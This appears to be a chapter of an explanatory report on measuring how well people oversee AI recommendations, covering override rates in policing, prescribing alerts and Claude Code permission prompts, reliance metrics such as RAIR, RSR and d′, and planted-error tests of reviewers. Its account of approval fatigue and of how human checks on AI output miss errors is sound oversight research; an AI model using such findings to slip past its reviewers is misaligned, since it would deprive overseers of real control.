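It is hard to say whether a 5% override rate is too low, because nobody has a clear error rate to compare it with. About 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk later reported further harm, but some of them would have been harmed even if every score had been accurate. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women (56%) had scores of negligible or low. About 85% of the women with active cases in late 2024 had low scores, so the victims were less likely than other women to have one. The comparison is rough because the two groups come from different years, and it doesn't show that officers were right to accept those 55 scores. The criminologist Juan José Medina told the BBC that there are no good answers about how police use the tool in their decisions.

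In hospitals, by contrast, doctors override most of the warnings they get from prescribing software that a drug may harm a patient. These warnings generally follow fixed rules, so they are simpler than most AI recommendations, but there are years of data on them. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites earlier studies in which doctors overrode between 56.3% and 95.7% of warnings about drugs that interact.

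Some of these overrides still follow part of the system's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If they did, well over half of the overrides followed at least part of the advice. Where officers can amend a recommendation, their office should therefore record amendments separately from rejections.

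Other overrides may be as automatic as approving an AI's output without reading it. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, prescribers who received 20 alerts or fewer over three years overrode 70% of them on average, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. Reviewers who checked 289 of the overrides considered only 29.4% appropriate. Doctors who received many alerts may have learned to dismiss them, though they may also have had different patients. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined a system whose designers had screened out many unimportant warnings. Doctors still overrode 60% of the alerts, but reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate, even though the sample came from the doctors who overrode most often.

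Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code. In its manual mode, it asks the user's permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a piece of work. The product's rejection rate is thus 3% or 39%, depending on which kind of decision is counted.

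Most permission requests are probably for harmless commands, so the 97% may be largely correct. An Anthropic experiment that showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command gives better evidence of inattention. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check.

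The 97% also excludes requests that users had set to be approved automatically. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures may also reflect differences between people who keep using the product and those who stop. Not every interruption is a disagreement. In 32% of interruptions the user supplied missing context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck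 or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

In all three settings, people mostly chose the option that let them continue working. Police officers did this by accepting the score and programmers by approving the command, while doctors did it by dismissing the warning. An organisation should find out which choice takes less effort before interpreting its override rate.

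### Willingness to disagree

The override rate depends both on how often officers think the AI is wrong and on how willing they are to act on that judgment. An officer with a low rate may be willing to contradict the AI but rarely see a reason to, or may often disagree and sign anyway.

Recording first judgements only partly separates real agreement from deference. When an officer disagrees at first and then switches, the AI may have pointed out something she missed, or she may still believe her own answer and have decided that arguing was not worth the trouble. A junior officer may hesitate to contradict a system that her managers chose. If supervisors query every override but never an acceptance, she risks criticism for disagreeing and almost none for agreeing, even when the AI turns out to be wrong. Workload adds to the pressure to agree, because overriding usually takes longer.

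Forms can make rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it in every case. The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool, or IPIC, in immigration enforcement. In a notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the Home Office describes IPIC as a set of business rules that recommend which action officials should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about the tool through freedom of information requests. Its report *Automating the hostile environment* says that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that targets and backlogs will push officials towards accepting.

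The government responds that a human official reviews every recommendation, according to Eastern Eye (2024). That does not meet the objection, since an official can review a case and still find it easier to accept the recommendation than to reject it. Privacy International's account shows that accepting takes less effort than rejecting, but it gives no figures for how often officials accept recommendations, so it does not show how much this changes decisions.

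The effect could be large. Suppose a benefits officer must decide 40 claims a day, with ten minutes for each, and every override requires a six-minute explanation. At the example's override rate, she would write about four explanations a day and lose 24 minutes, enough time for more than two claims. If her manager counts only finished claims, she has a reason to accept recommendations she doubts.

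Dropping the explanation would remove the imbalance, but the office would lose its record of why officers disagree. It could instead ask for one sentence of evidence whether the officer agrees or disagrees with the recommendation. To measure the form's effect, it could randomly assign claims to the old form or the new one and compare override rates. Suppose officers override 7% of recommendations on the old form and 11% on the new one. Because random assignment makes the two groups of claims alike on average, the four-point gap comes from the form.

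### Measuring willingness

An anonymous survey can reach the disagreements that officers never act on. Questions about specific events work better than general ones such as "Do you feel free to disagree with the AI?", which invite the approved answer. Useful questions for the benefits office would include:

- In the past month, how many times did you accept a recommendation that you thought was probably wrong?
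- What stopped you from overriding it the last time this happened?
- If you overrode the AI and turned out to be wrong, what would happen to you? What would happen if you accepted its recommendation and that turned out to be wrong?

Comparing the two halves of the last question shows whether officers think mistaken overrides are penalized more heavily than mistaken acceptances. The office could also describe an imaginary claim with a doubtful recommendation and ask officers what they would do. Half of the officers, chosen at random, would read that a supervisor checks all overrides, and the other half would read nothing about a supervisor. If the first group is less willing to override, the prospect of a check discourages overrides. People may still be more willing to override in a survey than at work, so the office needs to compare the answers with what officers do on real claims.

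Comparing teams provides that check, as long as the teams handle similar claims. A team that deals mainly with self-employed claimants may override the AI more often because the AI makes more mistakes about irregular incomes. The cleanest approach is to allocate claims to teams at random. If that is impractical, the office can compare override rates within each type of claim.

Suppose two teams each decide 1,000 randomly allocated claims. Team X overrides 3.9% of recommendations and Team Y 10.9%. Team X might be worse at noticing problems, or less willing to act on them, and first judgements help to tell which:

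| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disagreement rate | 26% | 26% |
| Switch rate | 85% | 58% |
| Override rate | 3.9% | 10.9% |

The teams disagree with the AI equally often before they see its answer, so the difference arises afterwards. Team X's officers may find the AI more persuasive, or they may be less confident in their own answers. The office can check the second explanation by looking only at claims where officers recorded high confidence in their first judgement. If Team X still switches far more often on those claims, and its officers report in the survey that their manager questions every override, then reluctance to override the AI is the most likely explanation. The office could test this by having the manager question as many acceptances as overrides and seeing whether the switch rate falls.

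The same comparison works between junior and senior staff, or between busy and quiet weeks, but it needs enough claims. With only 100 claims per team, the override counts would be about 4 and 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

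## Whether people disagree in the right cases

An override rate can't show whether officers disagree with the AI in the right cases. To find out, the benefits office has to separate the claims the AI got right from those it got wrong and see what officers did in each group. Researchers use several formulas for this, and the officers' "over-reliance" is 52%, 40% or 12% on the same data, depending on the formula.

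### Three scoring schemes

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 studies in their review into three schemes. Ten studies use the traditional scheme, which compares the final decision with the AI's recommendation and ignores the person's first judgement. Another ten use the appropriateness scheme, introduced by Max Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, which scores only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. The other two use the 2023 dominance scheme of Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which labels each combination of first judgement, advice and final decision by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed.

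| First judgement | AI | Final decision | Claims | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 720 | Appropriate | Not scored | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 126 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 54 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
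| Right | Wrong | Right | 48 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 32 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Over-reliance | Not scored | Detrimental reliance |

Under the traditional scheme, over-reliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that officers followed (52 of 100, or 52%). Under-reliance is the share of its correct recommendations that they rejected (54 of 900, or 6%). An office can calculate both without recording officers' first judgements, as long as it knows the right answers.

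The appropriateness scheme has two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the claims where the officer was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which she switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the claims where she was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which she kept her own. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formal definitions, which for the benefits office give:

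RAIR = 126 ÷ (126 + 54) = 70%

RSR = 48 ÷ (48 + 32) = 60%

If officers kept their own right answer 60% of the time, the AI misled them in the other 40%. The traditional figure is 52% because it also counts the 20 claims where the officer had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) leaves out such cases because a person who already agreed with the system shows no clear sign of relying on it.

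An office that wants to know how many of the AI's errors get past its reviewers should report 52%, since a family wrongly refused support is no better off if the officer made the same mistake independently. If the office wants to know how often the AI's advice leads officers to abandon a right answer, it should report 40%. An appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis gives another formula, which divides by all 260 initial disagreements and puts over-reliance at 12% and under-reliance at 21%. Readers should therefore check which two counts were used to calculate an over-reliance rate before comparing it with another.

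The dominance scheme uses "over-reliance" in yet another sense. Its "beneficial over-reliance" means giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which everybody else would call appropriate reliance. The scheme does cover every case, including the 20 shared mistakes that RAIR and RSR leave out. For an office's own reports, the plain counts in the table also cover every case, with less risk of confusion.

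### Why RAIR and RSR belong together

RAIR and RSR tend to move in opposite directions. An officer who always adopts the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and one who never does has the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people who saw explanations built around examples had a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than people whose explanations listed the features the AI had used. But their RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than that of people who saw no explanation. If the study had reported only RAIR, the examples would have looked like a clear success.

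Averaging the two measures would hide how unevenly they affect the result. In the 1,000 claims, officers and the AI start out agreed on 720 right answers, so

right decisions = 720 + 180 × RAIR + 80 × RSR

With RAIR at 70% and RSR at 60%, the office again makes 894 right decisions. If example-based explanations raised RAIR by ten percentage points and lowered RSR by ten, the office would gain 18 right decisions and lose eight. Overall accuracy would rise, but officers would fail to correct 60 of the AI's errors, up from 52. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm those errors do.

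Some researchers report a single number, the accuracy of final decisions on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. For the office, this is 174 of 260 claims, or 67%. On these claims, where their judgement made a difference, the officers would have done slightly better by always siding with the AI, which was right on 180, or 69%.

### Measuring the AI's influence

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, including Cabitza, 2026) extends the dominance scheme with measures of how strongly an AI affects people and in which direction. It applies these measures to four studies of clinicians. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries on 120 MRI scans, and in another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on 12 X-rays. The table compares those two studies with the benefits office.

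| Measure | Benefits office | X-ray | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the AI | 90% | 72% | 71% |
| Dominance strength: answers changed after advice | 16% | 24% | 6% |
| Dominance orientation: changes for the better minus changes for the worse, as a share of all changes | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| AI decision impact: odds of a right decision with advice, divided by the odds without | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.06 |
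| Automation bias: odds of being misled by wrong advice, divided by the odds of resisting it | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias: odds of rejecting right advice, divided by the odds of adopting it | 0.40 | 0.20 | 6.94 |

The X-ray and MRI studies have nearly the same agreement rate, but the clinicians behaved quite differently. The radiologists rejected correct advice several times as often as they adopted it, and the AI barely changed their accuracy. The orthopaedists used the AI's advice well, but their study contains only 84 decisions, so its figures are rough. All four studies tested clinicians on old cases.

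AI decision impact is the easiest of these measures to misread, because it compares people only with their own unaided work. The officers' odds of being right rose from 4 to 1 unaided (800 right, 200 wrong) to 8.4 to 1 with advice (894 right, 106 wrong), which gives the 2.1. The AI alone would have had higher odds, 9 to 1.

The two bias measures mostly restate the information in RSR and RAIR. Campagner and colleagues prefer them partly because they use all 1,000 claims, which they say can reduce uncertainty. Using all the claims makes little difference here, since only the 48 and the 32 claims provide information about resisting wrong advice. A rough 95% interval for the office's automation bias runs from 0.41 to 1.04. By Campagner and colleagues' formula, automation bias equals 1 when RSR is 50%, meaning officers are as likely to be misled as to resist, and it has no upper limit. Their statement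 that it equals 1 when RSR is zero contradicts this formula.

Unlike RAIR and RSR, their measure of appropriate reliance accounts for advice that influences someone without changing her answer. When the officer and the AI are both right, the case counts as appropriate only if the officer became more confident, and when both are wrong, only if she became less confident. The benefits office records confidence once, before the advice, so it could only narrow its score to between 17% and 91%. Asking about confidence again after the advice would give an exact score, but the measure would still be flawed for experts. An officer who is already certain and right can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so the formula counts her sound decision as a failure.

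"Appropriate influence" then compares that score with what chance would produce. It was below zero in three of the four medical studies, which may be partly due to the flaw. The influence index is simpler: the agreement between the final decisions and the AI, corrected for chance, minus the same figure for the first judgements. By design, it measures how persuasive an AI is, regardless of whether the AI was right. The index was 0.27 for X-rays and zero for MRI. At the benefits office, raw agreement rose from 74% to 89.8%, but correcting for chance requires the actual answers, because two parties who both refuse most claims will often agree by accident.

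### Telling good advice from bad

Suppose a manager urges officers to stand by their own judgement, and RSR rises from 60% to 80%. The officers may have become better at spotting the AI's errors, or they may be overriding it more often whether it is right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a way to separate these two explanations. Schoeffer and colleagues note that researchers have already applied it to people looking for AI errors.

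Here the signal is an AI error and the response is an override, so overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit and overriding a right one is a false alarm. In the 260 cases where officers initially disagreed with the AI, they overrode 48 of 80 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 60%, and 54 of 180 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 30%. The hit rate is the same as RSR, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus RAIR.

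Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures the ability to tell the two kinds of recommendation apart:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−0.52) = 0.78

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means that officers override wrong recommendations no more often than right ones. General readiness to override has its own measure, the criterion:

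*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] = 0.14

A positive *c* means some reluctance to override, and a negative one means eagerness.

If the manager's campaign raises RSR to 80% but officers get no better at telling good advice from bad, so *d′* stays at 0.78, the false-alarm rate must rise to about 53% and RAIR falls to about 47%. Officers would be more independent, but right decisions would drop from 894 to about 869.

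Comparisons between groups need the same care. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled had a better RSR than the benefits officers, but mainly because they tended to keep their own answers, whether right or wrong. Their average rates imply a *d′* of about 0.43, just over half the officers' *d′*.

The same calculation over all 1,000 claims gives a much higher *d′*. Officers overrode 48 of the AI's 100 errors and 54 of its 900 right recommendations, so the hit rate is 48%, the false-alarm rate is 6% and *d′* is about 1.5. Most of the increase comes from the officers' knowledge of housing claims. Because they are usually right, they tend to agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong, even before they weigh its advice. Officers who always kept their first answer without looking at the recommendation would get only 800 claims right, but they would have a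 hit rate of 80%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a *d′* of about 1.7, which is higher than the real officers' *d′*.

For that reason, an office that records first judgements should report the 0.78, along with *c*, as its measure of how well officers weigh advice. The all-claims figure is still useful where people see the AI's answer from the start, because no other figure is available, but the office should label it as a measure of officers' knowledge and their use of advice combined. It should never compare one kind of figure with the other. The formula assumes bell-shaped curves of equal width, and it gives no finite result when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens when an officer has few cases.

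*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates the difference between readiness and discernment. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised participants' appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points when the advice came as one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the AI broke it into parts. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. Their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

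### Relying too little, or in the wrong cases

So far the officers' score has had no realistic target. Nobody can keep every right answer and drop every wrong one, because some of the AI's errors look exactly like its successes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets the target at what a perfectly rational person would achieve with the same information. It then divides the shortfall into the part due to following the AI too much or too little and the part due to following it in the wrong cases.

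To apply this, the benefits office needs some idea of when the AI is reliable. Suppose it finds that 800 of the claims are routine and 200 are unusual, for instance because the claimant is self-employed. The AI is right on 95% of routine claims and 70% of unusual ones. Officers' first judgements are right 80% of the time on both, and within each group their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

| | Routine | Unusual | All |
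|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 608 | 112 | 720 |
| Only the AI right | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| Only the officer right | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The calculation has four steps.

1. Find the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the officer. Here that is the AI, with 900 right.
2. Find the best rule. In a routine disagreement the AI is right 152 times out of 184, so a rational person follows it. In an unusual disagreement the officer is right 48 times out of 76, so a rational person backs the officer. This gives 720 + 152 + 48 = 920.
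3. Find the best result at the officers' actual level of reliance. Officers adopted the AI's answer in 158 of the 260 disagreements. A rational person allowed only 158 would spend them all on routine claims, where the AI has the advantage, and would expect about 131 to be right. Keeping the officer's answer in the other 26 routine disagreements would yield about four or five more, and in the unusual ones 48. With the 720, that makes about 903.
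4. Compare this with what the officers achieved, which was 894.

The officers fell 26 decisions short of the best rule. About 17 of those (920 − 903) are what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, which here comes from following the AI too seldom, since the best rule follows it in 184 disagreements. The other nine (903 − 894) are discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong claims. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the most that combining person and AI could add. Here that is 20 decisions, so the reliance loss is 85% and the discrimination loss 45%. The two shares add up to more than 100% because the officers ended below the baseline.

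The officers rely on the AI too little, even though they accept 52% of its errors. The best rule also accepts 52 of those errors: 20 where the officer was wrong too, and 32 on routine claims where accepting the AI's answer was reasonable given the information available. Its RSR is 60%, the same as the officers'. It does better only because it adopts more of the AI's right answers, with a RAIR of 84%. Guo and colleagues argue that judging reliance by whether each recommendation later proved right leads to this kind of contradiction. Part of a high over-reliance rate may reflect the limits of the information people have rather than carelessness.

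The two losses have different remedies. A reliance loss may mean that people have a wrong idea of how accurate the AI is, in which case the office could tell them. Officers may not realize that when they disagree with the AI on a routine claim, the AI is right 83% of the time. To reduce a discrimination loss, the office could help officers tell cases apart by flagging unusual claims on the screen or giving examples of where the AI tends to fail. Guo and colleagues also suggest better incentives and procedures that make people think before they accept advice. Raees and Papangelis list such procedures and second opinions among the measures that have improved reliance in experiments, while the common kinds of explanation mostly made no difference. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that one remedy may affect both losses. Flagging unusual claims would probably also make officers more willing to follow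 the AI on the rest.

The method's weak point is how it groups cases. If the office hadn't separated routine from unusual claims, the best rule would be to follow the AI in every disagreement, and the target would fall to 900. If it treated every claim as its own group, the rational person would know the answer to each disagreement in advance and get 980 right. The officers would then appear to lose 22 decisions to their level of reliance and 64 to poor discrimination, which reverses the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit with every case treated as unique and a lower limit with similar cases clustered together, using held-back data to check that the clusters are not too fine. An office should calculate both limits too, and act on the diagnosis only if it holds at both.

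Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments this way, using the upper limit and confirming their conclusions with the lower one. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not helped, and Bansal and colleagues suspected this was because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so reducing their general trust in it would not have addressed the main problem.

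Another experiment asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was far better at it than they were. Even the ideal reasoner could hardly improve on the AI alone, so the experiment could not have shown people and AI together doing better than either alone, however good the explanations were. Comparing the ideal reasoner with the AI alone is also worthwhile before setting up human review. If the best rule gets 902 cases right and the AI alone gets 900, accuracy is a poor reason to have a reviewer.

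The last experiment compared judge-first and AI-first procedures for predicting whether defendants would be rearrested. Judging first brought people's reliance closer to the best level, but they were slightly worse at choosing the cases in which to follow the AI. The procedure may therefore reduce reliance loss without improving those choices.

Besides the grouping, the method is limited because it requires a first judgement for every case. It also treats the final decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't yet fit awards where an officer might settle on a figure in between.

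### Judges and hiring managers

Experiments rarely show what happens when professionals overrule a system in their ordinary work, but two studies by economists do. In both, the results of the average override were discouraging.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who set bail after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% outperformed it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked more than the others did, and to overreact less to striking events. The results of the Dane County bail trial were more favourable to judges, indicating that its simple formula would have done worse alone. The value of discretion evidently depends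 on the system as well as on the people overruling it.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test's recommendation. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule it more often made worse hires on average, as measured by how long the workers stayed. If managers had been using knowledge that the test missed, their exceptions should have produced better hires. The study compares managers with one another, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. The test was also simpler than most AI systems.

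The judges' results show why relying on an office-wide average can be misleading. At the benefits office, 47% of overrides were right, but the officers might all be similarly accurate, or a few might be excellent while many guess. The office might train everyone in the first case and send disputed claims to the excellent ones in the second. Finding out which is true takes a lot of data. By the usual statistical standards, an office needs roughly 190 scored overrides by one officer to tell whether that officer's overrides are right 60% of the time or half the time. At an override rate of 10.2%, the officer would have to handle about 1,900 claims to produce that many.

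### How much uncertainty to expect

The measures in this section depend on few claims, even when the office has scored a thousand. RSR uses only the 80 where the officer was right and the AI wrong. If officers kept their answer in 48 of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 70%, so the office can't quite rule out that officers are as likely to give up a right answer as to keep it. RAIR uses 180 claims, and its interval is somewhat narrower, at 63% to 76%. The interval for a *d′* of 0.78 is about 0.4 to 1.1, which excludes zero.

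Smaller samples are nearly useless for this purpose. A sample of 100 claims would contain about eight relevant cases, and if officers kept their answer in five of them, the interval for RSR would run from 31% to 86%. To estimate an RSR of 60% to within five points either way, the office would need about 370 such cases, or some 4,600 judge-first claims. Comparing periods is even harder. If RSR rose from 60% to 70% after a training course, with 80 cases in each period, the change could easily be due to chance. These intervals also assume that claims are independent. If one officer who rarely changes their answer supplies a quarter of the cases, the true uncertainty is larger, and the office should calculate it by resampling officers as well as claims.

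In small batches, random overriding can also appear to beat even an accurate AI, so ranking individual officers is risky. If the AI is wrong on one of ten claims and an officer overrides one at random, she has a 10% chance of a perfect score. In an office of 20 such officers, two would be expected to outperform the AI in a monthly ranking based on ten claims each, and they would probably be different officers the next month.

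An office can't fill the gap with typical values from research. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, mostly crowd workers doing online tasks for pay, and in nearly half the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. An experienced benefits officer knows more about her cases than a crowd worker knows about hotel reviews, and she has more to lose from a wrong decision or from contradicting her manager's new system. Either difference could change RAIR and RSR substantially. Expertise doesn't always improve them, since the MRI radiologists ignored most of the good advice they got.

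## Testing reviewers with known errors and unaided work

As an AI becomes more accurate, its ordinary cases provide less evidence of how well people catch its errors. The benefits office's 1,000 claims contained 100 AI errors. If a new version is right 99% of the time, the next 1,000 claims will contain about ten. Suppose officers catch six of them. The 95% interval for their catch rate runs from 31% to 83%, which is too wide to show whether they are poor reviewers or very good ones.

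The office also has to find those ten errors, and a re-reviewer's own mistakes can easily outnumber them. If she is wrong on 2% of claims, she will make about 20 mistakes.

Reviewing also becomes harder when errors are rare. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and an officer who encounters one wrong recommendation in 100 claims is doing something close to passive monitoring.

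The office can get the missing evidence by planting errors, which are wrong recommendations inserted to see whether reviewers catch them. Because the office made each error, it knows the right answer.

### Running a planted-error test

Suppose the office wants to plant 40 errors among 4,000 claims, which 20 officers share equally.

1. Choose realistic errors. The AI's own past mistakes are the best source, such as a monthly wage read as a weekly one, or an overlooked exception. Test staff can feed the AI an altered copy of a file, so that both the recommendation and its explanation are wrong in the system's usual style. The officer sees the true file.
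2. Set the difficulty. Two experienced colleagues who will not take the test try each item with plenty of time. If neither can find the error from the file, a miss would say nothing about the officer. If both see it at a glance, a catch would say very little.
3. Insert the errors rarely and at irregular intervals. Here each officer meets about two in 200 claims. With an AI that is 99% accurate, even this doubles the number of wrong recommendations that officers see.
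4. Stop the false recommendation before it takes effect. The safest item is a copy of a closed claim, presented as new. If the office has to use live claims, the software should hold every decision on a planted item until a second person releases it. The hold should be the default, so that a software failure delays a letter instead of sending a wrong one. The officer then decides the claim again with the AI's real recommendation.
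5. Debrief the officer soon afterwards, whether or not she caught the error. An officer who never learns that an error was planted may conclude that the AI is worse than it is and start rejecting sound recommendations.
6. Score the results, and keep the planted items out of the ordinary override statistics and any data used to retrain the AI.

### Scoring catches and false alarms

Suppose the officers catch 28 of the 40 planted errors, or 70%. A standard formula for the 95% interval around a share *p* of *n* cases, called the Wilson interval, is:

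[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With a catch rate of 70% on 40 planted errors, the interval runs from about 55% to 82%. Using 160 planted errors would narrow it to between 62% and 77% at the same catch rate.

The office should count a catch only if the officer's stated reason identifies the planted fault, because an officer who overrides 3% of recommendations at random would "catch" about one of the 40.

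The catch rate also depends on which errors the office planted. Suppose it planted 20 misread wages and 20 overlooked exceptions, and officers caught 18 of the misread wages and ten of the overlooked exceptions. If four fifths of the AI's real errors are overlooked exceptions and the rest are misread wages, the expected catch rate in ordinary work is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%.

A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, so the test also has to include correct recommendations on claims whose right answer the office has already established. The office can then count the four outcomes that *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes for airport screeners, and calculate *d′* from them.

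When an AI is very accurate, false alarms can easily outnumber the errors caught. If the AI is right on 99% of claims, it makes ten errors in every 1,000, and officers who catch 70% of them correct seven. Officers who wrongly reject more than about 0.7% of the 990 correct recommendations introduce more errors than they remove. If they reject 3%, they introduce about 30, and accuracy falls from 99% to 96.7%. Human review could still be worthwhile if the seven corrected errors would have done far more harm than the 30 new ones.

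Measuring such a low false-alarm rate requires many cases. If officers wrongly reject three of 400 sound recommendations, the rate is 0.75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 2.2%. The office still could not tell whether its reviewers were improving or reducing accuracy.

### Precedents in baggage and breast screening

Airports have used planted errors for years. In threat image projection, the X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. Screeners get frequent feedback on whether they spotted these false threats, and the airport records their hit rate, the share they detect. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

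Screeners detected 88% of projected threats at the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). This hit rate probably overstates how often they would detect real threats, because some projected ones look wrong. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, they considered 34% of them unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share rated unrealistic was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was inside a bag.

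Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the hit rate suitable for comparing screeners, because those with higher rates also do better on a certification test. A benefits office should be similarly cautious about treating its catch rate as the share of real errors that officers stop. It could check whether its planted items are recognisable by mixing them with genuine AI errors and asking officers outside the test to pick out the planted ones.

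The airports' records can also be used to measure difficulty. Riz à Porta and colleagues calculated how often screeners had missed each stored threat over a year, using at least 29 appearances per threat. An office that reuses its items could do the same, and retire any that officers always catch or have started to recognise.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become readier to decide that nothing is there. Airports use threat projection partly to counteract this by making threats more common. Planting errors therefore changes the performance it is meant to measure, and an office that records a 70% catch rate while planting them may record a lower rate once it stops.

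Breast-screening radiologists read test sets, which are collections of past mammograms for which biopsies or later follow-up have established who had cancer. All the readers can see the same images, so differences in their scores do not come from differences in their patients, and no patient is at risk. But the scores are a poor guide to how many cancers a reader finds in ordinary screening, because readers know they are being tested and the sets contain a much larger share of cancers.

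The two kinds of test are useful together because a test set of closed claims shows how many errors officers can catch when they are looking for them, while planted errors show how many they catch during ordinary work. If officers catch 90% in the test set and 55% at work, they know how to recognise the errors, and the office should look at workload and attention before it pays for more training.

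### What to tell staff, and how to protect claimants

Planting an error deceives an officer about the claim she is reviewing. The office can limit the deception by telling staff in advance that tests take place, what they are for, who sees the results and what happens after a miss. Officers then don't know which claims are tests, but they know everything else about the process. Complete secrecy might give a more natural result the first time, but once officers found out, they would have reason to distrust their managers and to suspect a trick in any unusual recommendation.

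Punishing individuals for their misses would usually be unfair and would damage trust. If each officer is given two planted errors, one who normally catches 70% has a 9% chance of missing both. The office should report results for teams, and judge individuals only if they have been given enough planted errors to support a conclusion.

Tests also affect claimants. Reviewing forty copies of closed claims at ten minutes each takes less than seven hours of staff time, but tests on live claims make families wait while the office checks and repeats the decision. Copies of closed claims expose people's personal details to another reader, so the office should change names and claim numbers. If a wrong recommendation could do harm before anyone could stop it, as in emergency medicine, the test should use only past or simulated cases.

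Officers who expect tests may check claims more carefully. If they do so all the time, claimants benefit. The measure is misleading if officers only look for the kinds of error that the office tends to plant, or relax once they have had their two tests.

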